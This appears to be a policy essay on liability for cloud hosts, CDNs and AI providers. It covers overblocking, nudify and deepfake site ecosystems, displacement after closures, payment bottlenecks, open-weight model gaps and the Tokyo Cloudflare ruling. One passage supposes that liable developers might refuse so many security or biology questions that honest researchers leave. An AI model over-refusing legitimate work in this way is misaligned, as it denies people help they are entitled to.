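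Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that mandatory liability for online shopping platforms can make consumers better or worse off. It is less likely to help them when the sellers can't pay damages. It is more likely to help if the platform can invest in screening those sellers, because liability encourages that investment, though the benefit depends largely on how good the screening is.

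### Why a liable provider may block too much

Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, accepts that internet companies should sometimes be liable for what their users do, but opposes making them pay for all the harm regardless of fault. A woman who posts photographs on her own server weighs what she gains from each one against what she might owe if it infringes copyright. Under such a rule, a web host that stores the photographs for a flat fee could owe just as much but gains nothing from storing one more, so it will delete photographs that are probably lawful.

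Hamdani's main example is Yale, which the band Metallica sued in April 2000 because its students were using Napster to copy music. Yale immediately blocked the service. It lost almost nothing by doing so, but its students lost any lawful use they made of Napster. Hamdani cites a survey in which 34% of 50 universities had blocked it. But universities began to refuse the music industry's requests once the press took an interest, so bad publicity can limit how much a provider blocks.

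Hamdani explains why competition does little to stop hosts from deleting too much, even though customers could leave. Customers often can't see how a provider filters. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some outgoing messages for months before its users learned it was deliberate. A host that advertises light checks attracts wrongdoers and gives plaintiffs evidence against it. Most people choose a host for its price and speed. American law also largely protects providers from suits by customers whose material they wrongly remove.

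The risk that liability will lead a provider to remove lawful material depends on how the provider earns money. An auction site takes a percentage of each sale, so it loses income when it removes an honest seller's item. Cloud hosts and API resellers that charge by use also lose income when they cut off a lawful customer, although their fee is usually a small part of what the customer gains. A model hub that offers free downloads loses nothing directly when it deletes a lawful model, so liability would probably cause the most unnecessary removals at hubs.

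Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses create benefits they aren't paid for. A restaurant attracts customers to the shops around it, but nobody suggests exempting it from health inspections in return. If internet access benefits other people, they argue, the government should subsidize it and still hold providers liable. This answers the claim that providers deserve immunity, but it doesn't show how to keep a liable host from turning away honest customers before a subsidy arrives.

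### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures and reasoning adapted from Hamdani's example about photographs. A cloud host has 10,000 customers, and 100 of them cause $20,000 of harm each. Each of the other 9,900 is worth $1,000 to society, including $100 in profit for the host. The example leaves out whatever the host earns from harmful customers to keep the sums simple.

The host can buy one of two screening systems, each costing $300,000. Screen 1 stops 70 of the harmful customers and refuses 2% of the lawful ones. Screen 2 stops 85 of the harmful customers but refuses 20% of the lawful ones.

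| | No screen | Screen 1 | Screen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful customers stopped | 0 | 70 | 85 |
| Lawful customers refused | 0 | 198 | 1,980 |
| Harm prevented | $0 | $1,400,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Value of lawful use lost | $0 | $198,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Cost of the screen | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Net effect on society | $0 | Gain of $902,000 | Loss of $580,000 |
| Host's cost under strict liability | $2,000,000 | $919,800 | $798,000 |
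| Host's cost if liable only without Screen 1 | $2,000,000 | $319,800 | $798,000 |

For society, Screen 1 is the best option, and Screen 2 is worse than having no screen. A host that faces no liability buys neither, because both cost money and it gains nothing from preventing harm to strangers.

Under strict liability, the host pays for all the harm that gets through, so it chooses Screen 2. Compared with Screen 1, Screen 2 saves the host $300,000 in damages and costs it only $178,200 in lost profit. But the extra refusals cost society almost $1.8 million in lawful use.

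A negligence rule avoids this if the court identifies the right precaution. Suppose the host is liable only if it does not run Screen 1. Running that screen costs the host $319,800, including a small loss of profit. Even if a court accepted Screen 2 as an adequate substitute, the host would still prefer Screen 1 because Screen 2 would cost $498,000.

Lower damages could also work. If the host paid $10,000 for each harmful customer it missed, Screen 1 would cost it $619,800 and Screen 2 would cost $648,000. The host would choose Screen 1 at any amount between about $4,600 and $11,900. However, victims would then recover only part of their losses. The method also fails for a provider that earns nothing from lawful users, such as a hub with free downloads, which would prefer Screen 2 to Screen 1 however low the damages were. Hamdani makes the same point about web hosts that charge a flat fee.

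The subsidy that Lichtman and Posner favor works surprisingly well here. Under strict liability, paying the host about $69 for each customer it keeps would be enough to make it choose Screen 1, at a total cost of roughly $670,000. The government would need to know a lot about the host's business to set the right amount, and voters may not like paying cloud companies to keep their customers.

Negligence also requires information, because a court has to know how many honest customers each screen turns away, and the host has little reason to publish its mistakes. Hamdani compares leaving the standard to courts with having a regulator set it in advance. A regulator can tell companies sooner what they must do, which reduces the temptation to block too much while the law is unclear, but courts can adjust more easily when the technology changes. AI detection tools change quickly, so a detailed regulation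 could be out of date before the first case under it.

A rule that applies only after a specific complaint, like California's, avoids much of this difficulty because the host doesn't have to screen everyone. Hamdani sees little danger that providers will remove too much when they know the material is illegal. They may still remove too much when a complaint could be false. Because a rule based on knowledge also gives providers a reason not to look for illegal material, Hamdani would pair it with some duty to monitor.

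The example depends heavily on how common abuse is. If fewer than about 36 of the 10,000 customers were harmful, even Screen 1 would cost society more than it saved. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the actual share of harmful customers at any large cloud host.

Screen 1 also prevents $1.4 million of harm only if the customers it blocks give up. Its operation and mistaken refusals cost society $498,000, so it stops being worthwhile once about 64% of the harm it blocks moves to another host or to people's own computers.

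Honest customers who are refused can also go elsewhere, which strengthens the case for screening. If they recovered half their value by doing so, Screen 1 would bring a net gain of about $1 million and Screen 2 one of $410,000. But other hosts may refuse them too if every host faces the same liability and buys the same screen.

### Why the host can't pass the bill to an unknown customer

Under strict liability, a host with Screen 1 still owes $600,000 for the 30 harmful customers it missed. The host may have a right to recover this money from those customers under an indemnity clause in its terms of service, like the one xAI is trying to enforce against a user.

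Lichtman and Posner explain when such contracts can replace a liability rule. If the driver of a delivery van is easy to identify and can pay for an accident, he and his employer can agree who will inspect the van and who will bear the remaining risk, whichever of them the law makes liable at first. But if the driver has no money, or witnesses saw only the company's name on the van, the employer would be happy to leave the liability with him. The victim would then collect little or nothing, and neither the driver nor the employer would have enough reason to be careful.

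The operator of a nudify site is hard to identify, and an indemnity clause may even deter the wrong customers. The operator accepts unlimited liability without reading the clause, while a careful business with assets could hesitate to agree to it.

If the 30 customers have disappeared, the host must pay the $600,000 out of its own profits or charge its other customers about $62 each. Its profit on each lawful customer is $100. If it passes on the charge, honest customers are in effect insuring victims against dishonest ones. That may be fairer than leaving the loss with the victim, but it will drive some honest customers to cheaper hosts that don't compensate victims.

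A deposit collected in advance is more useful than a promise to pay. Lichtman and Posner imagine a system in which people post a small bond with each email and lose it if the message contains a virus. A host could similarly hold a deposit from customers who won't identify themselves. It would then only need to link the abuse to an account, not find the person behind it.

Deposits have two weaknesses. An operator will treat a $500 deposit as a business expense if the site earns more than that before the host closes it. A larger deposit keeps out more of these operators, but it also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Shavell (2005) identifies a related disadvantage of rules that require people to own a minimum amount before doing something risky.

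### What happened to copyright notices

The fear that liable providers will block too much is easier to test on copyright than on AI, because hosts have had a strong legal reason to obey removal notices since 1998. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. About 28% raised other doubts, such as a possible fair use defense or a badly identified work.

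Urban and Quilter (2006) had earlier reached a similar result. They examined 876 notices and found that almost a third raised a substantial legal question. Of the notices that asked Google to remove search links, 57% came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. AI companies might use complaints in the same way, for instance to get a rival's image generator suspended during a product launch.

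These numbers do not measure wrongful removals. The researchers judged the notices mainly by reading them, and a doubtful notice may still be correct. Most of the requests in the larger study were automated and concerned search links, and a company loses less by removing a link than by taking down a paying customer's website. Interviews in the 2016 study are better evidence of how providers behave. Some providers said they removed material when they were unsure, because they feared liability, and that customers rarely used the counter-notice procedure to object.

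The direction of the error fits Hamdani's argument, but the studies can't show whether a cloud host would behave more like Screen 1 or Screen 2. A complaint about an openly advertised nudify site should be easier to judge than one about fair use. Complaints about general image generators and sites with consenting adult performers are closer to the copyright cases, because the material alone may not show whether it is lawful.

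### What happened after FOSTA

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It created a federal crime of running an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and removed part of Section 230's protection in trafficking cases. Within days of the final vote, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section. Most people who advertised there were looking for a partner and had no connection with trafficking.

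The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had prosecuted the new crime only once in almost three years, partly because prosecutors had already succeeded with other charges. Craigslist had therefore given up a large and mostly lawful service in response to a risk that seldom led to a prosecution. Hamdani's argument predicts this behavior, because Craigslist had charged nothing for most personal ads and so lost little money by closing the section.

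The evidence on safety is weaker. Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed sex workers for *Erased*, a report by the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling. About 72% of the 98 people who answered online said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Advertising online had helped some sex workers check clients before meeting them.

The survey had no comparison group, and people who had suffered most may have been more likely to answer. Federal authorities also seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, a few days before President Trump signed FOSTA. The survey therefore shows what respondents experienced in that period, but not how much of it FOSTA caused.

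The comparison with AI is closest for services with both lawful and unlawful uses. A reseller that could be held liable might refuse every app that makes sexual images, including those that use only fictional characters, much as Craigslist closed all its personal ads. Closing a nudify site would do no similar harm, because the site has few honest customers and nobody depends on it for safety. That difference is a good reason to base a law on a service's main purpose, as California did.

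### What happened to investment in cloud companies

Liability can also discourage people from starting or funding a provider. The best-known study of this risk concerns a 2008 Second Circuit ruling for the cable company Cablevision, which wanted to let subscribers record programs on its servers instead of a box at home. Film studios and television networks argued that this infringed their copyrights, but the court held that Cablevision itself was not making the copies or publicly performing the programs.

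Lerner (2011) compared venture capital investment in cloud companies in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling, taking account of investment in other information technology. He estimated that the ruling increased investment in American cloud companies by $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, also examined French and German rulings against similar recording services and found that investment fell in those countries.

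The opposite results in different countries make coincidence less likely. Still, the American ruling came just before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis and while Amazon's cloud business was growing quickly, and a comparison with Europe may not fully remove those influences. More investment also isn't always better for society, since some of it could go to companies whose customers cause harm that they don't pay for.

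The ruling also concerned a company's direct liability for an ordinary consumer service. Making hosts pay for nudify sites they have received complaints about would affect a much smaller part of their business. Strict liability for everything customers do would be a bigger change, and it would be hardest on small hosts because one large judgment could bankrupt them. If they closed, honest customers would have fewer alternatives when a large host refused them by mistake.

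*Cox* could provide a more relevant test, because it reduced the copyright risk of serving known infringers in the United States but did not change European law. Researchers could compare investment in American and European hosting companies before and after the ruling in March 2026, though rapid growth in AI spending would make the ruling's effect hard to isolate.

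## Would harmful deployments stop, or move elsewhere?

In the worked cloud-host example, screening stopped being worthwhile once about 64% of the harm it blocked moved to another host or to people's own computers. Nobody appears to have measured what share of blocked harm moves elsewhere for a real AI service. But researchers have recorded which companies supply sexual deepfake sites, and what happened after some of those sites lost a supplier.

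### Many sites, few suppliers

In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis linked Amazon or Cloudflare to 62 of 85 nudify sites by manually reviewing the sites and inspecting their source code. They counted hosting and content delivery together, so some of the 62 may keep their files and their model on another company's servers.

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, ran a larger survey of 181 sites that make sexual images from photographs of real people. Together, the sites drew about 40 million visitors a month, according to ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Automated checks of public records, such as domain registrations and security certificates, showed that Cloudflare delivered or protected 104 of the sites and Vercel delivered 28. Namecheap had registered 65 of the web addresses.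 ISD notes that these are mainstream vendors and that nothing suggests they know they are serving such sites. ISD found the sites through search engines and social media posts, so its list leaves out services that people can't find that way.

In *The Backbone of Abuse*, published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety in September 2026, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined sites that publish finished deepfakes (Cole, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, 2026). From 400 web addresses, they identified 88 sites that hosted AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, including 38 dedicated to such images. For the dedicated sites, Cloudflare accounted for 33 of 43 hosting identifications and 34 of 54 content delivery identifications (Novaknown, *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running*,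 2026). Google had supplied security certificates for 31 of the 38.

A site can have several identifications for one type of service, so 33 of 43 is a share of identifications, not of sites. A lookup may name a CDN as the host, so some sites that appear to be hosted by Cloudflare may keep their files elsewhere. The researchers also found WordPress in 24 of 27 identifications of the software that manages a site's pages. WordPress replied that anyone can install its free software and that it has no control over the resulting sites, but Farid pointed out that the related company WordPress.com does host sites. Most of the people depicted were celebrities, because the researchers had to be able to recognize an image as fake.

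All three surveys are weakest on the supplier that matters most in example A, the company whose processors run the image model. Public records rarely identify that company. They show which company responds to a visitor's browser, but the model may run in another data center under a separate contract.

A supplier with a large market share can still be easy to replace. Google and Let's Encrypt issued the certificates for 88% of the sites in ISD's survey. Both services are free and automatic, so a site that loses one can quickly switch to the other. When ISD looked closely at 28 busy sites, it also found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator, because the addresses in each group used the same icon file. There may be fewer operators than the number of sites suggests, which helps prosecutors, but an operator who loses one site may already have another running.

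### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes itself grew out of Reddit's ban on its own deepfakes forum. It opened in 2018, a week after the ban, and became the largest public community for making and sharing sexual deepfakes, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). It closed on May 5, 2025, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that the vote led the provider to leave.

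In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) estimated the effect of these two events on 4chan and on two large pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B. Activity on such sites rises and falls for many reasons, so they used a method called synthetic control instead of simply comparing posts before and after. For each site, they found the combination of sections unrelated to deepfakes whose weekly activity had most closely followed the deepfake section before the events. They then used that combination to predict how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the events. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual number of posts and the prediction.

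As a check, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as though the events had affected it instead. A result counts as significant here if the deepfake section departed from its prediction more sharply than any ordinary section did.

| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap from the prediction | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes and other fakes | Posts | +737 | Yes |
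| Website A, deepfakes and other fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | Yes, but with only ten sections to compare |

People use the 4chan section to ask strangers for sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a deepfake, usually of a private individual such as a girlfriend, coworker or classmate. Activity in the deepfake sections stayed above the predicted level for most of the five months that followed, and it did not fall significantly on any of the three sites.

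The study is good evidence that the law and the closure together did not reduce deepfake sharing on these sites, but weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes' users moved to them. MrDeepFakes had fewer than 50,000 posts in total, or well under 200 a week on average. Website A's gain alone was several times larger, so former MrDeepFakes users are unlikely to account for all of it unless they began posting far more often. Better and cheaper image generators could explain some of the rest. The study's comparison with ordinary pornography would not control for this, because better generators would mainly increase deepfakes.

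The timing is also difficult to interpret. Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, as a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act approached. 4chan was also offline from April 14 to April 25, returning shortly before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the American law, the British law and the closure. The study ended in September 2025, months before platforms had to comply with the American law's 48-hour removal rule, so it can't show what effect enforcement would have.

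It also doesn't show how many of MrDeepFakes' visitors stopped looking for deepfakes when the site closed. Some may have stopped, while newcomers elsewhere more than replaced them. In that case, the closure prevented some abuse even though the total rose.

Evidence of displacement is clearer in an older case, the closure of two large sex-advertising sites around the time Congress passed FOSTA. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that within months advertisements and visits had increased significantly at offshore sites beyond the reach of American law. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

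### Suing operators and seizing sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, and the case later grew to cover 22. By February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis, 11 of the sites had shut down, "at least in California". They may still be available elsewhere, because a site can block Californian visitors and keep serving everyone else. Two defendants had settled, the city expected to win against three others because they had not responded, and after 18 months it was still trying to deliver the court papers to another.

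Traffic to the leading sites did not fall in the meantime. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten of the top nudify sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Customers of the closed sites may have contributed to that growth. But nobody knows how quickly traffic would have grown without the lawsuit, so we can't tell from these figures whether the lawsuit failed. ISD counted 161 million visits over three months to the top ten sites on its list, but that list includes face-swapping and image-editing tools, so its total isn't comparable with Indicator's.

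Apple and Google seem to have made nudify apps harder to find. ISD easily found such apps in both companies' stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned nothing in June. Customers could still substitute face-swapping apps from the same store, like those in San Francisco's July letters, but people who don't already know what such apps can do may not find them.

Governments have also begun to seize sites that publish deepfakes. The U.S. Justice Department seized several domains in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with videos depicting about 1,200 people (Bradbury, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, 2026). It is too early to know whether other sites have replaced them.

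*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) found 47 Google results from a deepfake site more than a month after authorities seized it. The results no longer led to the images, but a stranger could still learn from them that the images existed. Shultz also reports that people increasingly make deepfakes with downloaded tools.

### Payments as a bottleneck

The trade in goods advertised through spam email is a more hopeful precedent for putting pressure on suppliers. Around 2010, sellers of counterfeit drugs, watches and software used thousands of web addresses but depended on a few banks to accept card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) found that these banks were a bottleneck. Brand owners made test purchases to learn which bank handled the money, then complained through the card networks. The banks closed the sellers' accounts, and a new merchant account was much harder to get than a new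 web address.

Nudify sites look vulnerable to the same tactic. ISD found references to Square on 39 of its 181 sites, to Stripe on at least 25 and to PayPal on 20. But it didn't test whether those payment methods worked, and some sites display familiar logos mainly to win customers' trust. Some of the sites that ISD examined closely had a "pay by card" button that sent the money through a cryptocurrency intermediary, so the payment may look to a bank like an ordinary purchase of cryptocurrency.

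One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and has built its own small payment network. It recruits "dealers" through a public Google form and promises them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The dealers take customers' money through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Cash App, then pass it on. Such a network is harder to close than a merchant account, but it is slow, expensive and dependent on people who may keep the money.

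The intermediaries that turn card payments into cryptocurrency could be the next bottleneck. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some sites accepted cards with the help of Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, sometimes through a company called Luxury Fintech. Apple and Google also have some influence, because people can buy Telegram's in-app currency, Stars, through their app stores. At least four of the 28 sites that ISD examined in detail accepted Stars. But if Apple or Google refused all purchases of Stars, they would also block many innocent ones, so Telegram is better placed to cut off a particular seller.

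Payment pressure doesn't work against people who don't charge. On 4chan, volunteers whom other users call "wizards" make the images for free and seem to do it for the admiration. The spam sellers had no unpaid competitors, because people supply counterfeit watches only for money.

### What determines whether abuse moves

Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022. Within days the forum was back at a Russian address, protected by the Russian company DDoS-Guard (Fortune, 2022). DDoS-Guard soon dropped it too. The forum then moved between several providers while its owner built his own protection against attacks, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The owner was determined enough to spend months on this, and users were willing to look for the site each time it moved.

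A nudify operator can usually move with little effort. ISD found that the most common setup uses standard web software behind Cloudflare, and an operator can quickly reinstall that software elsewhere. Operators can also use hosts in permissive countries. Website A seems to rely on infrastructure linked to Belize, changes providers often and, as far as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could tell, ignores removal requests. If only one supplier refuses a site, moving it may take the operator little more than an afternoon. ISD therefore recommends that suppliers act together, which would leave the operator with fewer and worse alternatives.

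An operator that moves also has to keep its customers. About half of the visits to ISD's top ten sites were direct, which generally means the visitor already had the address. Another quarter came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. Each move breaks some of these routes, but sites can repair them. At least 12 of the 181 sites pay affiliates to send them customers, and affiliates can replace a broken link. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions. Telegram bots often include instructions for finding a substitute if Telegram removes them.

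Closing a nudify site may stop many of its customers but not some of the most dangerous ones. Casual users are the most likely to give up. A teenager who finds a site through a search and pays a dollar for a picture may not bother to buy cryptocurrency, install a model or ask strangers on 4chan. Such users could account for a large share of the harm, because making an image of a classmate takes little planning when the tool is easy to find. A man who has spent months collecting images of one woman will probably look for another tool.

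Open-weight models limit what any supplier can prevent. ISD found guides on 4chan that explain how to download a model, generate images at home and share them through anonymous websites. People who follow these guides pay nobody and need no cloud host. Installing a model takes some skill, but one person with a suitable computer can make images for hundreds of others. Of the posts ISD collected from one 4chan board, 43% were explicit requests for a nudified picture.

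Closing an openly advertised nudify site after a complaint could be justified even if 80% or 90% of its users went elsewhere, because it costs much less than the screening in the worked example and harms few honest customers. Screening every customer of a cloud host would need much better evidence that the abuse ends.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Sexual deepfakes are common, and the total harm depends on how many people make them. If a third of users stop when a service closes, there will be roughly a third fewer victims. But a single user who moves to another provider might be enough to cause a disaster, such as a cyberattack on a hospital network or the release of a dangerous virus.

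Displacement is a weaker objection to provider checks when most attempts to cause harm would fail anyway. Suppose that ten people want to use AI to cause a catastrophe, and that provider checks make each of them 90% likely to give up. If anyone who continues is certain to succeed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 65%. But if each person who continues has only a 1% chance of success, the checks reduce the overall risk from about 10% to about 1%. This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the ten people as alike, when the skilled and patient ones are the most likely both to find another provider and to succeed.

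Anyone can rent a server that will run a nudify model, but only a few companies have the strongest AI models, and they keep them closed. An attacker who needs the best available model can't get it by switching hosts. Unless he steals it or gets access through a shadow API, he has to use a somewhat weaker open-weight model.

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind on December 3.

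The gap seems somewhat larger for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

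Public benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones, since developers can train their models to do well on benchmarks they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. None of these estimates is specifically about biological weapons.

If a duty on the developers of closed models stopped all misuse of those models, it would delay the spread of a given ability to attackers by perhaps four to ten months. That delay can be valuable in cybersecurity. When a new model is much better at finding software flaws, its developer can give trusted companies early access so they can patch their products before an open-weight model catches up. Many organizations are slow to install patches, so the delay would protect some of them much better than others. The delay is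 worth less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than a few months and human bodies can't be patched like software.

The delay also protects only against abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. An attacker who could succeed with last spring's best closed model can probably now succeed with an open-weight one, without safeguards or monitoring. Strict liability for closed models might even encourage the switch to open-weight models. Developers might respond by refusing so many questions about security or biology that honest researchers would move to open-weight models too and help improve them.

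The duty could also be placed on model hubs or cloud hosts. Hubs could decline to distribute a model with dangerous abilities, but the Chinese companies behind Kimi and GLM can publish their models on sites outside the United States. Cloud hosts might have more influence, because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so someone who wants to run one privately will often have to rent processors. But hosts normally can't see how a customer uses a privately run model, so they would have to rely on knowing who the customer is.

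Liability also becomes a weaker incentive as the harm grows, because Shavell's argument about wrongdoers who can't pay applies equally to providers. An API reseller with $5 million in assets has no more to lose from a $10 billion cyberattack than from a $5 million one. Amazon or Google could pay for much more, but even their assets would not cover a severe pandemic. For these harms, liability is a poor substitute for a rule requiring particular precautions, which a regulator can enforce against small resellers and large developers alike before anyone has been hurt.

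## Should a provider answer for letting customers stay anonymous?

A cloud host can ask who a customer is before renting out a processor, but some infrastructure companies ask for very little. A working email address is typically enough to start using Cloudflare, according to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Says Piracy Liability Ruling Has Global Implications; Publishers Disagree*. A victim who obtains a court order may then find that the company doesn't have the customer's real name. In November 2025 a Tokyo court gave this as one of its reasons for holding Cloudflare liable for a customer's piracy.

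### The Tokyo judgment against Cloudflare

A Cloudflare customer ran two websites that offered 4,082 manga titles free and without permission. Four major Japanese publishers each sued Cloudflare over one title, including *One Piece* and *Attack on Titan*. Cloudflare's content delivery network delivered the pages to readers and hid the address of the sites' server.

The first publisher complained to Cloudflare in April 2020 and the last two in November 2021. Idei (2026), one of the publishers' lawyers, reports in *クラウドフレア訴訟の概要* that monthly visits rose from 9 million to almost 300 million between April 2020 and December 2021. At the publishers' request, a federal court in California ordered Cloudflare to reveal what it knew about the operator. Cloudflare complied, but the address it had for one site was just "Vietnam", and the address for the other belonged to an unrelated beer warehouse.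 Cloudflare stopped serving both sites in March 2022, about six weeks after the publishers sued it in Tokyo.

The Tokyo District Court (2025) rejected the claim that Cloudflare had itself transmitted the manga illegally. The operator had loaded the files and set up the service, and Cloudflare's servers then worked automatically. But Japan's Civil Code also makes people liable for aiding a wrong, and the court held that Cloudflare had negligently done so. After *Cox*, an American court in a copyright case would require the provider to have intended the infringement.

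In the court's view, Cloudflare helped the operator serve an enormous audience efficiently by answering an estimated 95–99% of requests from its own copies. It also made the operator unusually hard to find. Cloudflare hid the sites' server and had simplified its sign-up procedure, and the judges inferred from the useless addresses that it had not checked this customer's identity at all. Even a successful court order would not expose the operator. Shueisha's *Victory Against Cloudflare, Inc. (Copyright Infringement Judgment)* (2025), the publishers' English statement, translates the judges' phrase for this as "strong anonymity".

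Japan has a safe harbor like the European one. It protects a provider unless the provider could have stopped the material and knew, or had good reason to know, that it was unlawful. Cloudflare argued that people often send false copyright notices and that its staff could not easily judge a site in Japanese. The court answered that every title carried the label "Raw-Free", in which "raw" is internet slang for a pirated copy, and that anyone who opened the site could see it was a piracy site.

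Cloudflare also argued that it could not stop delivering one title without dropping the whole site. The court considered dropping the whole site acceptable because the other titles were almost certainly pirated too and helped attract readers. It added that Cloudflare would not have silenced anyone, because the operator could still publish from its own server. Cloudflare had used the same fact to argue that dropping the sites would achieve nothing. Both arguments are harder to make for a cloud host, because closing the account takes the site offline, at least until the operator finds another host.

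The judges allowed Cloudflare one month after each notice to investigate and end the service, and held it liable for the piracy that followed. They estimated the publishers' losses at about ¥3.6 billion, based on an estimate of how many chapters people had read, and did not accept Cloudflare's limited role as a reason to reduce that figure. The publishers had claimed only part of their losses, so the court ordered Cloudflare to pay about ¥500 million ($3.3 million) plus interest.

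Cloudflare called the ruling very regrettable and said it would appeal, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Court Orders U.S. IT Firm to Pay Damages over Pirated Manga* (2025). It had already told the U.S. Trade Representative that such a ruling "would set a dangerous global precedent" and make American CDNs limit their services abroad, TorrentFreak reported. In February 2026 it filed its appeal brief with Japan's Intellectual Property High Court, arguing that neutral infrastructure should not be responsible for other people's content, according to the summary in Sekiguchi's *Cloudflare files Japan appeal brief in landmark manga-piracy case* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

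The lawyer Ebata (2026), in *Don’t Aid pirates*, thinks the judgment would not automatically extend to CDNs that properly check their customers. That seems right, but the missing checks were not enough by themselves to make Cloudflare liable. If it had dropped the sites within a month of the first notice, it would have owed the publishers nothing, whoever ran them. The judgment also leaves open whether a CDN with perfect customer records could keep serving a site it knew to be illegal.

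Japanese courts had rarely gone this far. Matsuo (2026), in *クラウドフレア事件*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, reviews ten earlier disputes over what a platform's users had done. The platform won nine of them and lost the tenth mainly because of its own conduct. Matsuo attributes the different result here to how serious and obvious the piracy was, how much Cloudflare's service contributed to it, and Cloudflare's part in hiding the operator. In one close precedent, from June 2022, the Intellectual Property High Court (2022) held two advertising companies liable for negligently aiding another piracy site, Manga-mura, because almost all of the site's income came from advertising.

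By this reasoning, a cloud host or CDN that serves the nudify site in example A would face a serious risk of liability in Japan if it did not have the operator's real name and ignored a detailed complaint for more than a month. The site's purpose is at least as obvious as that of a piracy site. The reseller in example B would have a better defense because dropping the app would also cut off users who have nothing to do with the threats or the fraud.

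### European rules on unidentified posters

Anonymity plays a narrower role in English law. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defense if it did not post the defamatory statement. A claimant can defeat the defense by showing that she could not identify the poster, that she sent the operator a proper complaint, and that the operator did not follow the prescribed procedure. Under the act, a claimant can identify a poster only if she has enough information to sue that person.

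Under the procedure, the operator has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster, who then has five days to reply. A poster who wants the statement to stay up must give the operator a name and postal address. If the poster refuses to let the operator pass these details on, the person complaining has to ask a court for them. If the poster does not reply, or gives details that are obviously false, the operator must remove the statement to keep its defense.

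The website therefore doesn't have to check anybody's identity until someone complains. This rule would be easy to adapt for cloud hosts. The host in example A could give the operator five days to supply a name and address, and close the account if the operator supplied only "Vietnam". The English act would not help the victim, because it covers only defamation claims over statements people post on websites.

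In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that holding the news site Delfi liable for anonymous comments did not violate its freedom of expression. Delfi had published an article about a ferry company, and about 20 of the 185 comments below it contained threats or abuse against the company's main owner. Delfi removed them the day his lawyers complained, but six weeks had passed by then. The Estonian courts awarded him about €320.

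One of the Court's reasons was that the victim had little chance of suing the commenters. Delfi let people comment without registering and had no system that would have helped a victim find them. The Court also considered that Delfi was a commercial publisher that invited comments on its own articles, and that the comments were plainly unlawful. It said that the case did not concern social media platforms or discussion forums where the provider supplies no content of its own. *Delfi* allows but does not require European countries to consider anonymity when they assign liability. A cloud host is also much further removed from its customers' harmful conduct than Delfi was from the comments.

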